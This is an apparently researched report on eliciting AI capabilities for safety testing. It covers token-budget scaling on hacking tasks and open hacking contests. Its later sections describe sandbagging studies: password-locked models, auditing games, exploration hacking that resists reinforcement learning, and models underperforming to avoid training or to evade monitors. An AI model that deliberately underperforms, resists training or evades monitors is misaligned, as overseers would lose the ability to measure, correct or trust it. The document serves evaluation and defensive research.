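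3. The tester works on the most important causes of failure and repeats the runs. This continues until no spurious failures remain and the tester has dealt with every major type of failure, or has fixed the top five and finds that new types are appearing.
4. The tester runs the model on held-out tasks. If a spurious failure turns up there, the tester can fix the problem and run the task again, patch it and continue from that point, or count the run as a success.
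5. The tester reads every run that fell short of full marks, explains why it did, and declares that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically.

| Kind of failure | Example | Treatment in the held-out test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The model refuses, or the scaffold cuts off its instructions | Fixed, or counted as a success |
| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea | Stands, after an honest attempt to fix it in development |
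| Trade-off | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Either treated as spurious, or worked on in development and then left to stand |

A behavioural failure should count as spurious only if an attentive person without special expertise could spot and correct it. The failure should also recur, mostly in the same direction. A model that always assumes tasks are easy probably needs only a small correction, while one that sometimes underestimates the difficulty and sometimes overestimates it has a deeper problem.

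How testers classify failures can change the result a great deal. In an invented example, a model succeeds in 40 of 100 held-out runs. Of the 60 failures, 12 are refusals or crashes, 8 are trade-offs and 40 are real. The score is 40% if all the failures stand, 52% if the tester counts the refusals and crashes as successes, and 60% if the trade-offs count too. METR's *Autonomy evals guide* acknowledges that the procedure can overestimate a model when testers wrongly treat failures as spurious. Overestimating is the better error for a safety test, though it could lead a developer to restrict a harmless model.

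METR included checks against the opposite error. A much higher score on the development tasks than on the held-out ones suggests that the tester tuned the scaffold too closely to the development tasks. Failures on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation. Rerunning tasks because of supposed faults should not lower the total score, and METR would treat a significant drop as evidence of gaming.

METR described the advice in its guidelines as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It had not yet run a full evaluation this way or confirmed that the three kinds of failure behave as expected. The guidelines accompany METR's 2024 protocol, which says that if a developer's team cannot get much more from a model in a month, this is moderately good evidence that nobody else will make huge gains without a large effort. But the team may have missed a simple trick, and later progress in the field could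 make the same gains easy.

### The gap on GPT-4

METR (2024) tried to measure how much further training and better scaffolding improve a model's performance. It tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks in programming, system administration, research and reasoning. With a simple scaffold, the raw pretrained model completed 5% of the tasks, and the version that OpenAI had trained further completed 30%. METR then added tools for browsing, file editing and structured reasoning. Its strongest scaffold also proposed eight possible actions at each step and took the one that a separately trained model rated highest. This raised the score to 38%, but the 8-point gain over the simple scaffold was not statistically significant.

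METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to dramatically raise the ability of a competently trained model, though it expected that substantial improvement was still possible. OpenAI's interface allowed METR only a limited form of fine-tuning, so someone with the model's weights might have achieved larger gains. However, METR had chosen some tasks because an agent could already do a few of them, which may have exaggerated the differences. Two open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simple one with the same model, so an evaluator's choice of ready-made scaffold can lower the model's score.

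A comment on the LessWrong post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* argues that the gap between what models can do and what people have got them to do has stayed stable or shrunk since GPT-4. Developers now use reinforcement learning to bring out abilities that outsiders once had to coax from a model. The commenter applies this argument mainly to tasks similar to the training tasks, run with the same token budget as in training, but an attacker can pay for a larger budget.

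### Larger token budgets

METR's GPT-4 agents stopped improving before using 500,000 tokens on a task. METR's protocol called for a budget of at least twice the cost of human labour on the task, and METR observed that agents seldom made good use of much more. By late 2025, this was no longer true for hacking tasks.

UK AISI and the security company Irregular re-tested older and newer models with much larger token budgets. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, recent models could productively use 10 to 50 times the usual number of tokens. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might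 reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. An attempt with the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and at most $60, which a persistent user could easily afford.

AISI's later work covers more kinds of task. One of its measures is the 80% time horizon, which is the length of the tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human.

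| Test | Change in budget | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow hacking tasks | 2.5 million to 50 million tokens | Leading time horizon rises from about 2 hours to 14 |
| Simulated company and industrial networks | 10 million to 100 million | Gains of up to 59% |
| Two software-engineering benchmarks | 1 million to 10 million | Performance rises by about 25% |
| HealthBench, medical conversations | Beyond the usual budget | No further gain |

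The hacking, software and medical results are from AISI's *More compute, more capability*, and the network result is from AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs grows roughly in line with how long the task takes a skilled person, so a low token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed the attack on the simulated company network with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI estimates that this attack would take an expert about 20 hours.

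Newer models also gained more from extra tokens than older ones. Testing with a fixed token limit can therefore underestimate both each model's ability and the progress between models. For models released over the previous year, AISI's trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the technical study behind much of this section, used up to 12 models and seven benchmarks, with five runs of each task. The scaffolds were deliberately simple but included compaction. In the main experiment, the model could submit up to 999 answers per run. In one version, it was told after each submission whether the answer was right. That feedback is realistic for a hacking exercise, but not for someone asking for help with a weapon.

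AISI now recommends reporting the score as a curve across budgets, and is trying to define the smallest budget beyond which a model can do no more. This revises METR's procedure, which fixed one budget per task. METR's later work has moved towards time horizons, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) lists research on how much the choice of scaffold changes them.

AISI still limits models to 2.5 million tokens when tracking time horizons, although it accepts that this limit and its simple scaffold understate what models can do. Without the limit, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. The capped score is useful for comparing models, but it is a poor estimate of what a well-funded attacker could achieve.

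### When more computing stops helping

An attacker can spend extra tokens on one long run or on several fresh ones. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares the two for budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens on four benchmarks. The best of ten independent attempts will beat a single further attempt with odds of 10 to 1, because each of the eleven is equally likely to be the best. Those odds correspond to 400 points on the Elo scale used for chess ratings, so fresh attempts gain 400 points for every tenfold increase in budget. Every agent in the study kept improving with more tokens, but the gain from lengthening a run declined after an initial peak. The study uses this to work out when to start a new run instead of continuing an old one.

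An attacker can keep the best answer only if they can recognise it. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that when ten leading models made parallel attempts, they often failed to select the best answer. Performance also plateaued in long runs. The study did not use methods that compress the history, such as compaction, which may partly explain why its agents plateaued while AISI's hacking agents kept improving.

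Defenders may benefit less from larger budgets than attackers do. In the tests reported in *Beyond Success Rate*, more money and tokens raised agents' scores on the Cybench hacking exercises. The extra money and tokens brought no meaningful improvement on a defensive benchmark, where agents search computer logs to reconstruct an attack. Those agents often kept searching after they had missed the crucial piece of evidence.

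### What $36 of computing can add

Hacking suits repeated attempts because success is usually obvious. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, measured how far an attacker with a very small budget could improve an open-weight agent without outside help. They allowed eight hours on one data-centre chip, at a cost of under $36, and considered five kinds of change:

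- more attempts at each task
- longer attempts
- prompts that the model itself revised after a failure
- further training on the model's own successful runs
- changes to the agent's workflow

The original agent solved 58% of 36 held-out InterCode tasks on a single attempt. The best improvement within the budget raised this to at least 81%, a relative gain of more than 40%. Revising the prompts helped most, and repeated attempts also helped substantially. However, the improved score counts a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, so it applies only where an attacker can retry.

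An attacker can try repeatedly against a downloaded copy of a program, but on a live network a few failed logins may lock the account. Wei and colleagues therefore judge attacks on live systems by the first attempt, which only preparation can improve. Training the agent on 33 of its own successful runs improved its performance on new tasks, but training for too long made its answers less varied and repeated attempts less useful.

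The InterCode tasks come from a contest for high-school students, and there are only 36, so each is worth nearly 3 percentage points. The exact gain therefore matters less than how little it took to achieve. Wei and colleagues recommend that testers increase the number and length of attempts until the score stops rising, and that they show it has stopped.

### Open contests

Letting outsiders try is another way to find out whether an in-house team has missed something. In March 2025, Petrov and Volkov of Palisade Research held a 48-hour contest, with a prize pool of $7,500, in which AI agents and human teams competed on 20 hacking challenges. They set the difficulty so that their own existing agent, React&Plan, would solve about half.

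| Agent | Work on its design | Solved, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| CAI | About 500 hours | 19 |
| Imperturbable | 17 hours | 19 |
| Palisade, with Claude Code | Off-the-shelf product with a prompt | 19 |
| Palisade, with React&Plan | Earlier in-house agent | 14 |

Four of the seven agents solved 19 challenges, and the best of them finished in the top 5% of 403 registered teams. Outsiders clearly improved on Palisade's earlier agent, but Palisade's own entry, which used the commercial coding tool Claude Code, did as well as the best outsiders. An in-house team that had tried the obvious alternatives would have found the same ability without a contest.

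A second contest later that month showed much clearer differences between the agents. CAI solved 20 of 62 challenges and finished in about the top 10%, while Palisade's three agents solved five, three and two. About two thirds of the challenges required connecting to other machines, which Palisade's scaffold could not do properly. The contest exposed a weakness that more internal testing with the same scaffold might well have missed.

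Few teams took part, however. Palisade invited nine offensive-security start-ups, but none accepted, and only two teams entered the second contest. A developer that relies on contests also has to give outsiders the model and the tasks, which makes contests hard to use for secret models or realistic weapons tests.

### Three ways to express the gap

Score points are the easiest unit to measure, and all the gaps above use them or something close, but they depend heavily on the difficulty of the test. A rise from 50% to 55% and a rise from 94% to 99% are both five points, but the second removes five sixths of the remaining failures. Differences between agents also disappear near the top of the scale. CAI and Palisade's Claude Code agent tied in the first contest, but CAI solved four times as many challenges in the second.

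Higher scores can also come from fitting the test instead of from general ability. *How to game the METR plot* notes that descriptions of many tasks behind METR's time horizons are public, so a developer could train its models on similar tasks. Scaffolds can be overfitted too. ARC Prize (2026) describes a contest entry whose author found that results on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard results. The entry's best run had all the extra components switched off.

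In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) divided post-training enhancements, the improvements people make to a finished model, into five types: tools, prompting, scaffolds, methods of choosing among answers, and methods of generating training data. To allow comparisons between different tasks, they measured enhancements by compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase the original training computation to get the same improvement. Suppose a model scores 40% alone and 55% with a search tool. If a model trained with eight times as much computation would score 55% without the tool, the gain is 8. According to Epoch AI's summary, some enhancements gave the same improvement as 5 to 20 times more training computation, at less than 1% of the cost.

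This unit excludes the added cost of running the model with the enhancement. Calculating it also requires a series of comparable models trained with different amounts of computation, which outsiders rarely have. An enhancement with a gain of 8 on one task may have a gain of 1 on another. The comparison has become harder since 2023 because developers now train models to work with tools and scaffolds, so the model without them is no longer a natural baseline.

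The third unit is the number of months until outsiders reach a given score. This is the closest to what a developer needs to know when deciding how long a test result will remain valid. For InterCode, the papers reporting 40% and 92% appeared about a year apart, but the later team needed only five weeks. The gap mostly measures how long it took before somebody tried. If no outsider ever attempts a private test, the gap is infinite, even when the score would be easy to improve.

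The effect of a larger token budget can also be expressed in months of model progress. In AISI's tests, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the time horizon from 2 hours to 14, a factor of seven, or 2.8 doublings. AISI estimates that the time horizon at the 2.5-million limit doubles every 4.7 months. If that trend continues, new models tested at that limit would take about 13 months to reach the time horizon that current models already reach with 50 million tokens. This calculation does not estimate how long a particular attacker would take.

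### From a benchmark to a real attack

None of these units measures harm. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, once it had access to the network, could on its own attack at least small, weakly defended company systems. Its performance on AISI's simulated networks was still rising at 100 million tokens, but those networks are easier targets because they lack security features that real ones often have. More tokens will not necessarily help against defenders who notice the attack and respond.

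Failure on a simulated network can also be short-lived. Models released up to February 2026 averaged at most 1.4 of the seven steps on AISI's industrial network, and the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested did not complete it either. McFadyen and colleagues report that a later version was the first model to complete both the industrial and the company network.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that testing an agent working alone can understate the risk, because the agent may fail at a step that a human could easily handle. An attacker can help the agent past that step and let it do the rest.

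## Whether a test has reached a model's hidden abilities

When a model fails a task in every scaffold a tester tries, the model may be unable to do the task, or the tester may have missed a method that would have worked. The transcripts can look the same either way. If the model has the ability, an attacker may find it later.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) offers working definitions. A model exhibits an ability if it performs well on typical examples of the task. It possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the ability itself, would lead it to perform well. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to act as a professional translator but couldn't include a French–English dictionary. An ability is hidden from a tester who knows of no prompt that works.

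### Why a model may do worse than it can

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is the most worrying explanation for a low score. It is also hard to detect. *Propensities Please* (2026) points out that testers would have to compare the score with the model's true ability, which they may not know.

Models can also underperform for more ordinary reasons. Redwood Research describes harm aversion, a learned reluctance to do dangerous tasks that may persist even in a helpful-only model. It also describes human imitation, in which a model that learned from human writing may approach a task as a person would, even when another approach would suit the model better. Developers can accidentally cause underperformance too. Unlearning may suppress an ability without removing it, and training against refusals may stop a model from openly refusing but not from quietly underperforming. Greenblatt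 and colleagues cite a finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

The remedy for a model's underperformance depends on the cause. Harm aversion probably affects many dangerous tasks, so Redwood expects developers can remove it by including a few such tasks in helpful-only training. But a model could sandbag on only a handful of important tests that this training doesn't cover. Testing a helpful-only model therefore deals with most ordinary causes, but a developer needs a separate argument to rule out sandbagging.

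### Hiding an ability on purpose

Researchers can't easily check an elicitation method on an ordinary model, because they don't know how much ability the model has. But they can hide a known ability in a model and see which methods recover it.

Greenblatt and colleagues used password-locked models to test whether elicitation can reach a model's hidden abilities. They trained models with about 7 billion parameters to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker one when it did not. The models' scores with the password showed how much ability they had. The researchers then tried to reach those scores without the password on four kinds of task: writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining faults in code, and answering multiple-choice questions.

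On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred, perhaps because each answer carries so little information. Demonstrations from one subject usually unlocked hidden performance in the others too, even when each subject had its own password.

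The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their own scores with the password, and more demonstrations didn't close the gap.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning without good demonstrations, grading each answer only as right or wrong. One version ran for 50 rounds. In each round the model produced 640 answers and trained on the best 64, for a total of 32,000 graded answers. This recovered most of the hidden performance on code and on explaining faults. It did much worse on mathematics, where the weak model that the locked one imitated rarely answered correctly, so there were few correct answers to reinforce.

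*The Elicitation Game* (2025) made hidden abilities harder to reach by adding circuit breaking to password-locked models. Circuit breaking trains a model so that its internal activations go off course when it attempts the locked task without the password. Prompting still recovered the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, in both the ordinary locked models and the circuit-broken ones. For code generation, only fine-tuning recovered it in the circuit-broken models, so a tester who had checked a prompting method only on multiple-choice questions would have trusted it too much. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), which proposes an activation-based alternative to fine-tuning, treats circuit-broken models as the limit of its method's robustness.

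### The auditing games

In these experiments the researchers knew that every model was hiding something. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest run by UK AISI in which the testers had to work out which models were hiding something. A red team prepared five models. Two underperformed unless a password was present, and three were harmless. A separate team of three or four auditors had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers without training the models, and then another 80 with training allowed. To win, they had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to each sandbagger and at most 50% to each harmless model.

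| Model | What it was | Auditors' estimate without training | Estimate with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed only on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless copy of a small model | 95% | 95% |

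Without training the models, the auditors classified only Oak correctly, missing Cedar and accusing all three harmless models of sandbagging. The red team had trained Cedar to reproduce the outputs of Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, so its mistakes looked like those of a genuinely weaker model. Yew, one of the harmless models, was Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing. The auditors had an openly labelled copy of Llama 3.1 8B to use as a trusted reference, but they still rated Yew 95% likely to be sandbagging, partly because they expected it to be more capable than the reference.

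Taylor and colleagues think the auditors probably exaggerated their estimates to meet the winning conditions. Five models are also too few to estimate a detection rate. Tossing a coin for each model would get at most one of the five right 19% of the time. In an easier trial game, where the harmless models had no odd habits, the auditors caught one of two sandbaggers and raised no false alarms.

The auditors fine-tuned every model except Yew on a single correct solution written by a stronger model, and Cedar's scores rose sharply on several tests. They ran out of time before they could train Yew or try this on the hacking exercises, so they continued to accuse Yew and wrongly cleared Oak. Later analysis showed that training on one demonstration would have raised Oak's hacking score by about 35 percentage points.

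The password raised the same score by only 13 points, so fine-tuning improved Oak by nearly three times as much as the red team had hidden. The size of a gain is therefore a poor measure of how much a model was sandbagging. Two harmless models, Baobab and the trusted reference model, also gained 10 points each on one of the tests, so an auditor who treated such a gain as proof of sandbagging would have wrongly accused both.

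These false alarms matter much less for estimating risk, because an attacker who can fine-tune the model gets the higher score whether the model was sandbagging or was just tested badly. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that, for now, developers focus on removing underperformance by training the model on the task itself. Developers still need detection to decide whether to trust a model with other work and to check that the training succeeded.

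Most other methods did worse. Prompts that were supposed to expose sandbaggers often improved harmless models at least as much as sandbaggers. Training the models not to refuse harmful requests didn't raise any model's score, although earlier studies had reported success with training data closer to the tests. Probes, which are simple classifiers used to detect signs of deception in a model's activations, correctly flagged Cedar. But double negatives also triggered them, and the auditors didn't trust the results enough to act on them.

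### Redwood's argument for fine-tuning

The experiments support fine-tuning as the best available method, but a developer also needs a reason to believe it will work on a model whose true ability is unknown. The usual procedure is to fine-tune on one set of tasks and measure the result on another. Redwood sets out what has to be true for that result to be trustworthy:

1. If the model underperforms on the test tasks, it also underperforms on the training tasks.
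2. The training signal punishes underperformance.
3. Underperformance that the training punishes disappears, including on the test tasks.

If sandbagging is narrow enough, it may not appear in the training tasks. Redwood gives the example of a developer who has ten dangerous tasks and randomly chooses five for training. If the model sandbags on only one of the ten, there is an even chance that this task is in the test set and that training never removes the behaviour. Oak behaved much like this, since training it on a general reasoning task raised its reasoning score by 7 points but did not improve its hacking score. Cedar, by contrast, underperformed broadly, and one science demonstration raised its hacking score by 17 points.

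Narrow sandbagging is easier to notice in other ways, however. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) tests a statistical check for answer patterns that are unusual given a model's overall score. At a threshold that falsely flagged 10% of 171 genuine models, the check caught 28 of 31 runs with targeted underperformance but only 11 of 31 with uniform underperformance. Fine-tuning on a few tasks works best against broad sandbagging, so the two methods complement each other. The runs used HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, so the rates may differ on tests of ability.

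Even a 10% false-alarm rate is a serious problem when sandbagging is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 models sandbag in the targeted way. The check would flag about 45 of them along with 95 honest ones, so two thirds of the models it flagged would be honest.

A model could also behave differently during training because it recognises that somebody else wrote the demonstration. It would then imitate the demonstration well but still underperform when writing its own answers. Redwood suggests making outside authorship harder to recognise by mixing human and model text irregularly within each demonstration.

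Whether training penalizes underperformance depends on who provides the training signal. If the demonstrators are worse at the task than the model, training rewards the model for copying their limitations. The Llama 7B result shows this happening. Greenblatt and colleagues say this result weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, in which Anthropic fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

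A model can have this problem even if it is less capable than people overall. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human participants did. An agent that learned to work like a human would lose whatever it gains from checking more often. Redwood replies that people can spend a week grading or writing something that an agent produces in five minutes, so poor supervision may not become a general problem until models are far more capable than humans. That reply is less convincing for tasks where nobody knows what a good strategy would be.

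The last premise, that training removes the underperformance it penalises, is plausible for supervised fine-tuning. If a model does badly because it reasons that it is being tested, training can improve its results by removing that reasoning. Learning not to sandbag is about as simple as learning not to refuse, which takes models very few examples. But if a model sandbags only rarely, training penalises it so little that the behaviour may survive, and that could matter when a single success is enough to cause harm.

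Reinforcement learning is more vulnerable because it can reinforce only what the model tries. If a model avoids its best strategies during training, which researchers call exploration hacking, the training can't reinforce them. If a model makes eight attempts at each question, and each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, only about 0.08% of questions will produce any success to reinforce.

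*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model can keep underperforming during reinforcement learning if researchers first train it to. The experiments used Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters. When the model was only prompted to underperform on a programming benchmark, reinforcement learning restored its performance within 100 steps, but when it had been trained to underperform, its score was still well below the original level after more than 500 steps.

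Answering consistently helped models resist reinforcement learning more than answering wrongly did. On multiple-choice biology questions, a model trained to pick wrong answers improved from 25% to over 50% under reinforcement learning. Another model, which followed a fixed rule and so tended to give the same answer on every attempt, did not improve. The version of reinforcement learning used compares several attempts at the same question, so there is nothing to learn from when every attempt earns the same reward. The models found it harder to resist training on tasks with finer grading, such as writing programs that can pass some tests and fail others.

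In one coding experiment, a model passed about 65% of tests normally but about 20% when there were signs of a safety evaluation. Reinforcement learning barely changed the lower score, but supervised fine-tuning closed the gap in about 100 steps. The demonstrations came from a smaller model, and the researchers kept only the good ones, so a weak model can provide adequate training data if someone can identify its best demonstrations.

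These results came from one family of models and one implementation of reinforcement learning, and a stronger procedure might have succeeded. Redwood also expects that people could counter the crudest exploration hacking by telling the model which strategy to try and checking that it did so, but this requires someone who knows a good strategy. The argument for fine-tuning is therefore stronger for tasks people can already demonstrate than for abilities beyond those of any available demonstrator.

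### Sandbagging in leading models

Redwood did not think the models of its time were capable of targeted sandbagging. More recent tests give less reason for confidence. Jang and colleagues placed 12 leading models in an environment with files about their own training and then gave them a virology test. A judge model read their reasoning and flagged runs where they had underperformed to keep the training from changing them. It flagged 23.3% of runs when the files were most informative and 17.9% when they were least informative. With 20 runs per model, that is 56 and 43 runs out of 240, a difference small enough to be chance.

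Jang and colleagues conclude that current models do not do this spontaneously. In a separate experiment, it was indeed rare when the system prompt told models only that they were in training. The 17.9% figure makes it hard to be confident in that conclusion, though it depends on how the judge interpreted the models' motives. Many other models reasoned about the training but still answered honestly.

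Models are much better at deliberately underperforming when they receive instructions. Gemini 3.0 Pro's accuracy fell by up to about 58 percentage points when it was given a strategy and a motive, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell by about 45. OpenAI reports that when it pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform in evaluations without being detected. This doesn't show that Astra sandbagged in its real tests, but it means a developer can no longer dismiss sandbagging on the grounds that the model is incapable of it.

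Developers mostly look for sandbagging by reading transcripts. According to the online notes *Sandbagging*, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade 1,000 transcripts from tests of Claude Mythos Preview for signs such as refusals and deliberate errors. Of these, 597 came from a helpful-only version working on biology. Such a review can catch a model that reasons openly about failing, as Jang and colleagues' models did, but a model like Cedar would probably pass.

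Asking the model directly is no more reliable. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to ordinary models. Llama 3.3 70B's answers falsely indicated sandbagging on three of the questions, and Llama 3.1 8B's did on six.

### Abilities hidden by accident

Researchers built the hidden ability into every test model, and an ability that goes undetected in an ordinary model may be different. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that a password-locked model can follow a simple rule, whereas an ordinary model's performance may depend on its circumstances in much more complicated ways. They also trained most of their models to be good at the task before locking them, which may have made the ability unusually easy to elicit.

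One experiment tested part of this concern with very small models that learned to hide the ability from the start of their training. Unlocking them took two to four times as many demonstrations as unlocking models that had learned to hide it later. Few demonstrations were still needed, but the task was artificial and involved strings of digits.

Unlearned models are a more natural comparison than locked models, because their developers were trying to remove knowledge rather than challenge testers. Che and colleagues recovered much of that knowledge with a few steps of fine-tuning, which suggests that the results from locked models apply more widely. But tests miss some abilities for reasons unrelated to the model's weights. OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score by changing two settings, because the scaffold had been throwing away the model's reasoning. Greenblatt and colleagues say that their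 method tests only for abilities that a prompt could elicit, not what a model could do with better tools or further training.

Real sandbagging could be easier to find than sandbagging simulated with a password lock, because a model that has to work out when to underperform may write out that reasoning. It could also be harder to find if the model adapts to attempts to elicit its abilities. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that success on a test model that is easy to unlock is weak evidence that the same method would work on a more capable one. Failure is more informative, because a method that can't recover an ability hidden behind a simple password probably shouldn't be trusted on anything harder.

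Redwood thinks success across several very different kinds of hidden ability would be reasonably strong evidence, since the argument for fine-tuning doesn't depend much on how the underperformance arises. However, researchers can hide only abilities they already know how to elicit, because otherwise they couldn't measure how much a method recovers.

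## How an upper bound is set

Fine-tuning often recovers abilities that researchers have hidden on purpose, but nobody can try every procedure that might bring out an ability. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token prompts (100,000²⁰), and an attacker can also change the scaffold, the token budget and the weights. An evaluator's best score, E, comes from testing a tiny fraction of these possibilities and doesn't prove how the model would score on the rest.

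A developer can still argue for the narrower claim that a stated attacker is unlikely to exceed a stated level over a stated period. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on ability, while Redwood Research defines a capability evaluation as something that produces one. They disagree mostly about what "upper bound" means. Barnett and Thiergart mean the most a model could ever do, while Redwood means the highest score that particular models will reach in a particular deployment. For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators need to consider only what humans can elicit.

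### Steps of the method

1. The developer chooses a stand-in attacker, which is a test team or altered model at least as dangerous as the real attacker it represents. Redwood calls this a bounding adversary.
2. The stand-in gets the best score it can on proxy tasks, which are safe exercises that resemble the harmful work.
3. The developer adds a safety margin to the score, to allow for better methods and for errors in the measurement, and compares the total with the capability threshold.
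4. The developer repeats the test before the margin runs out.

A red team, such as the 100 contractors who represent lone terrorists, stands in for a human attacker. An altered copy, such as one fine-tuned on the task, stands in for a model that might be sandbagging. A developer may need both, because even a very skilled red team could get a misleadingly low score from a sandbagging model.

*Safety Cases* (2024), an early guide to arguing that an AI system is safe, accepts that red teams will miss some routes to harm. It asks only that the team be "sufficiently competitive" with the attackers. To show this, the developer has to work out who the attackers might be, what resources they have and how motivated they are to cause a catastrophe. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades company policies, gave one policy 75% for matching its elicitation to likely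 attackers. The policy tied the effort to the attackers' resources but lacked detail on what those resources were.

The developer also needs to set a threshold before seeing the results. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends agreeing on it while designing the test, and suggests it could be a level above what attackers can already do. A company that sets the threshold after seeing a score of 57 will be tempted to choose 60 rather than 55, so that the score falls below it.

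Proxy tasks should vary in difficulty, because a model that fails at a complete cyberattack may be one step short of success or far from it. *Safety Cases* therefore recommends measuring performance on easier versions and on component tasks, so that the developer can see how far the model is from the dangerous level.

### A worked margin

Let g be the gain in points per month that the developer expects from better methods, m the number of months the claim has to cover, e the allowance for error and C the threshold. The model passes if

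E + g × m + e < C

In this invented example, the threshold is 60, the stand-in scored 40, the expected gain is 1.5 points a month and the error allowance is 8. If the model stays on the developer's servers and the next test is in six months, the margin is 6 × 1.5 + 8 = 17. The upper bound is therefore 40 + 17 = 57, which is below the threshold, so the model passes.

Now suppose the developer wants to release the weights, which can't be recalled, and needs the claim to hold for three years. The margin is 36 × 1.5 + 8 = 62 and the total is 102, so the model fails. Scores can't exceed 100, so a straight line describes three years of progress poorly. But the total reaches the threshold after eight months, so the model would fail even if progress slowed considerably after that.

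The outcome depends heavily on the assumed gain.

| Assumed gain per month | Total after six months | Total after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points | 49.8, passes | 58.8, passes |
| 0.7 points | 52.2, passes | 73.2, fails |
| 1.5 points | 57, passes | Over 100, fails |
| 2 points | 60, fails | Over 100, fails |
| 4.3 points | 73.8, fails | Over 100, fails |

Two of these rates come from real tests. METR tried scaffolds on GPT-4 that represented roughly a year of METR's own progress, and they added 8 points, or about 0.7 a month. Published scores on the InterCode hacking exercises rose by 52 points in about a year, or about 4.3 a month. Neither figure is reliable, but a developer could defend either as a guess. The six-month release passes at the lower rate and fails at the higher one.

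Research offers little help in choosing between them. In 2023 Davidson and colleagues called for studies of how fast post-training enhancements improve, partly to help decide how large safety margins should be. Eli and Joel tried to predict these gains in *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, but warned that their write-up contained a lot of guesswork.

Progress may also come in jumps. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a better elicitation method could suddenly raise performance on both dangerous tasks and the easier ones meant to give warning. In the example, a new scaffold that added 15 points would push the total past the threshold in its first week, months before the retest.

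If the score of 40 comes from 100 independent tasks, chance error alone is about 8 points at 95% confidence (1.645 × √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.08), which uses up the whole error allowance. Nothing is left to cover a trick the red team missed or differences between the exercises and a real attack. Running more tasks reduces the chance error but not these other two sources of error.

Retests have to become more frequent as the score rises. Suppose the stand-in scores 47 after six months. That leaves 5 points for further improvement (60 − 47 − 8), or a little over three months at 1.5 points a month. If running the test and tightening the safeguards take two months, the developer has to start the next test after about one month. A fixed schedule, such as Anthropic's former triggers of six months or a fourfold increase in computing, is easier for outsiders to check but may be too slow near the threshold.

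METR proposed an actual number in its 2024 protocol. It sorts tasks into levels, each covering tasks four times as long as the last, and adds up the model's average success rates on the levels to get L. The model's horizon in hours is then

H = 4^L ÷ 60

A model that succeeds at everything up to an hour and nothing longer completes three levels, so its horizon is 64 ÷ 60, or about 1.07 hours. METR judged that a model with a horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even after a fourfold increase in scale. It called this bound very conservative. AISI has since measured horizons of several hours on hacking tasks. Its measure is different, but probably no leading model would still pass under METR's rule.

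### Fixed deployments

Redwood limits its argument to fixed deployments, in which the models and their environment do not change. Real deployments change constantly because people keep publishing better methods. Redwood therefore divides time into short periods and treats the deployment as fixed within each. The developer tests under conditions that conservatively approximate current ones, then tests again when conditions have changed.

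The developer can also change the deployment, by giving a hosted model a new tool or a larger token limit. The model may also change through use. *Safety Cases* gives the example of a model that keeps learning from its conversations and, after hundreds of them with biology professors, works out steps towards making a weapon. Changes like these call for a new test, even if none is due.

Retesting helps only while the developer can still restrict or withdraw the model, which is no longer possible once the weights are public. The original test would then have to cover every method people invent while copies remain in use, and its stand-in would have to represent all the researchers who will work on the model.

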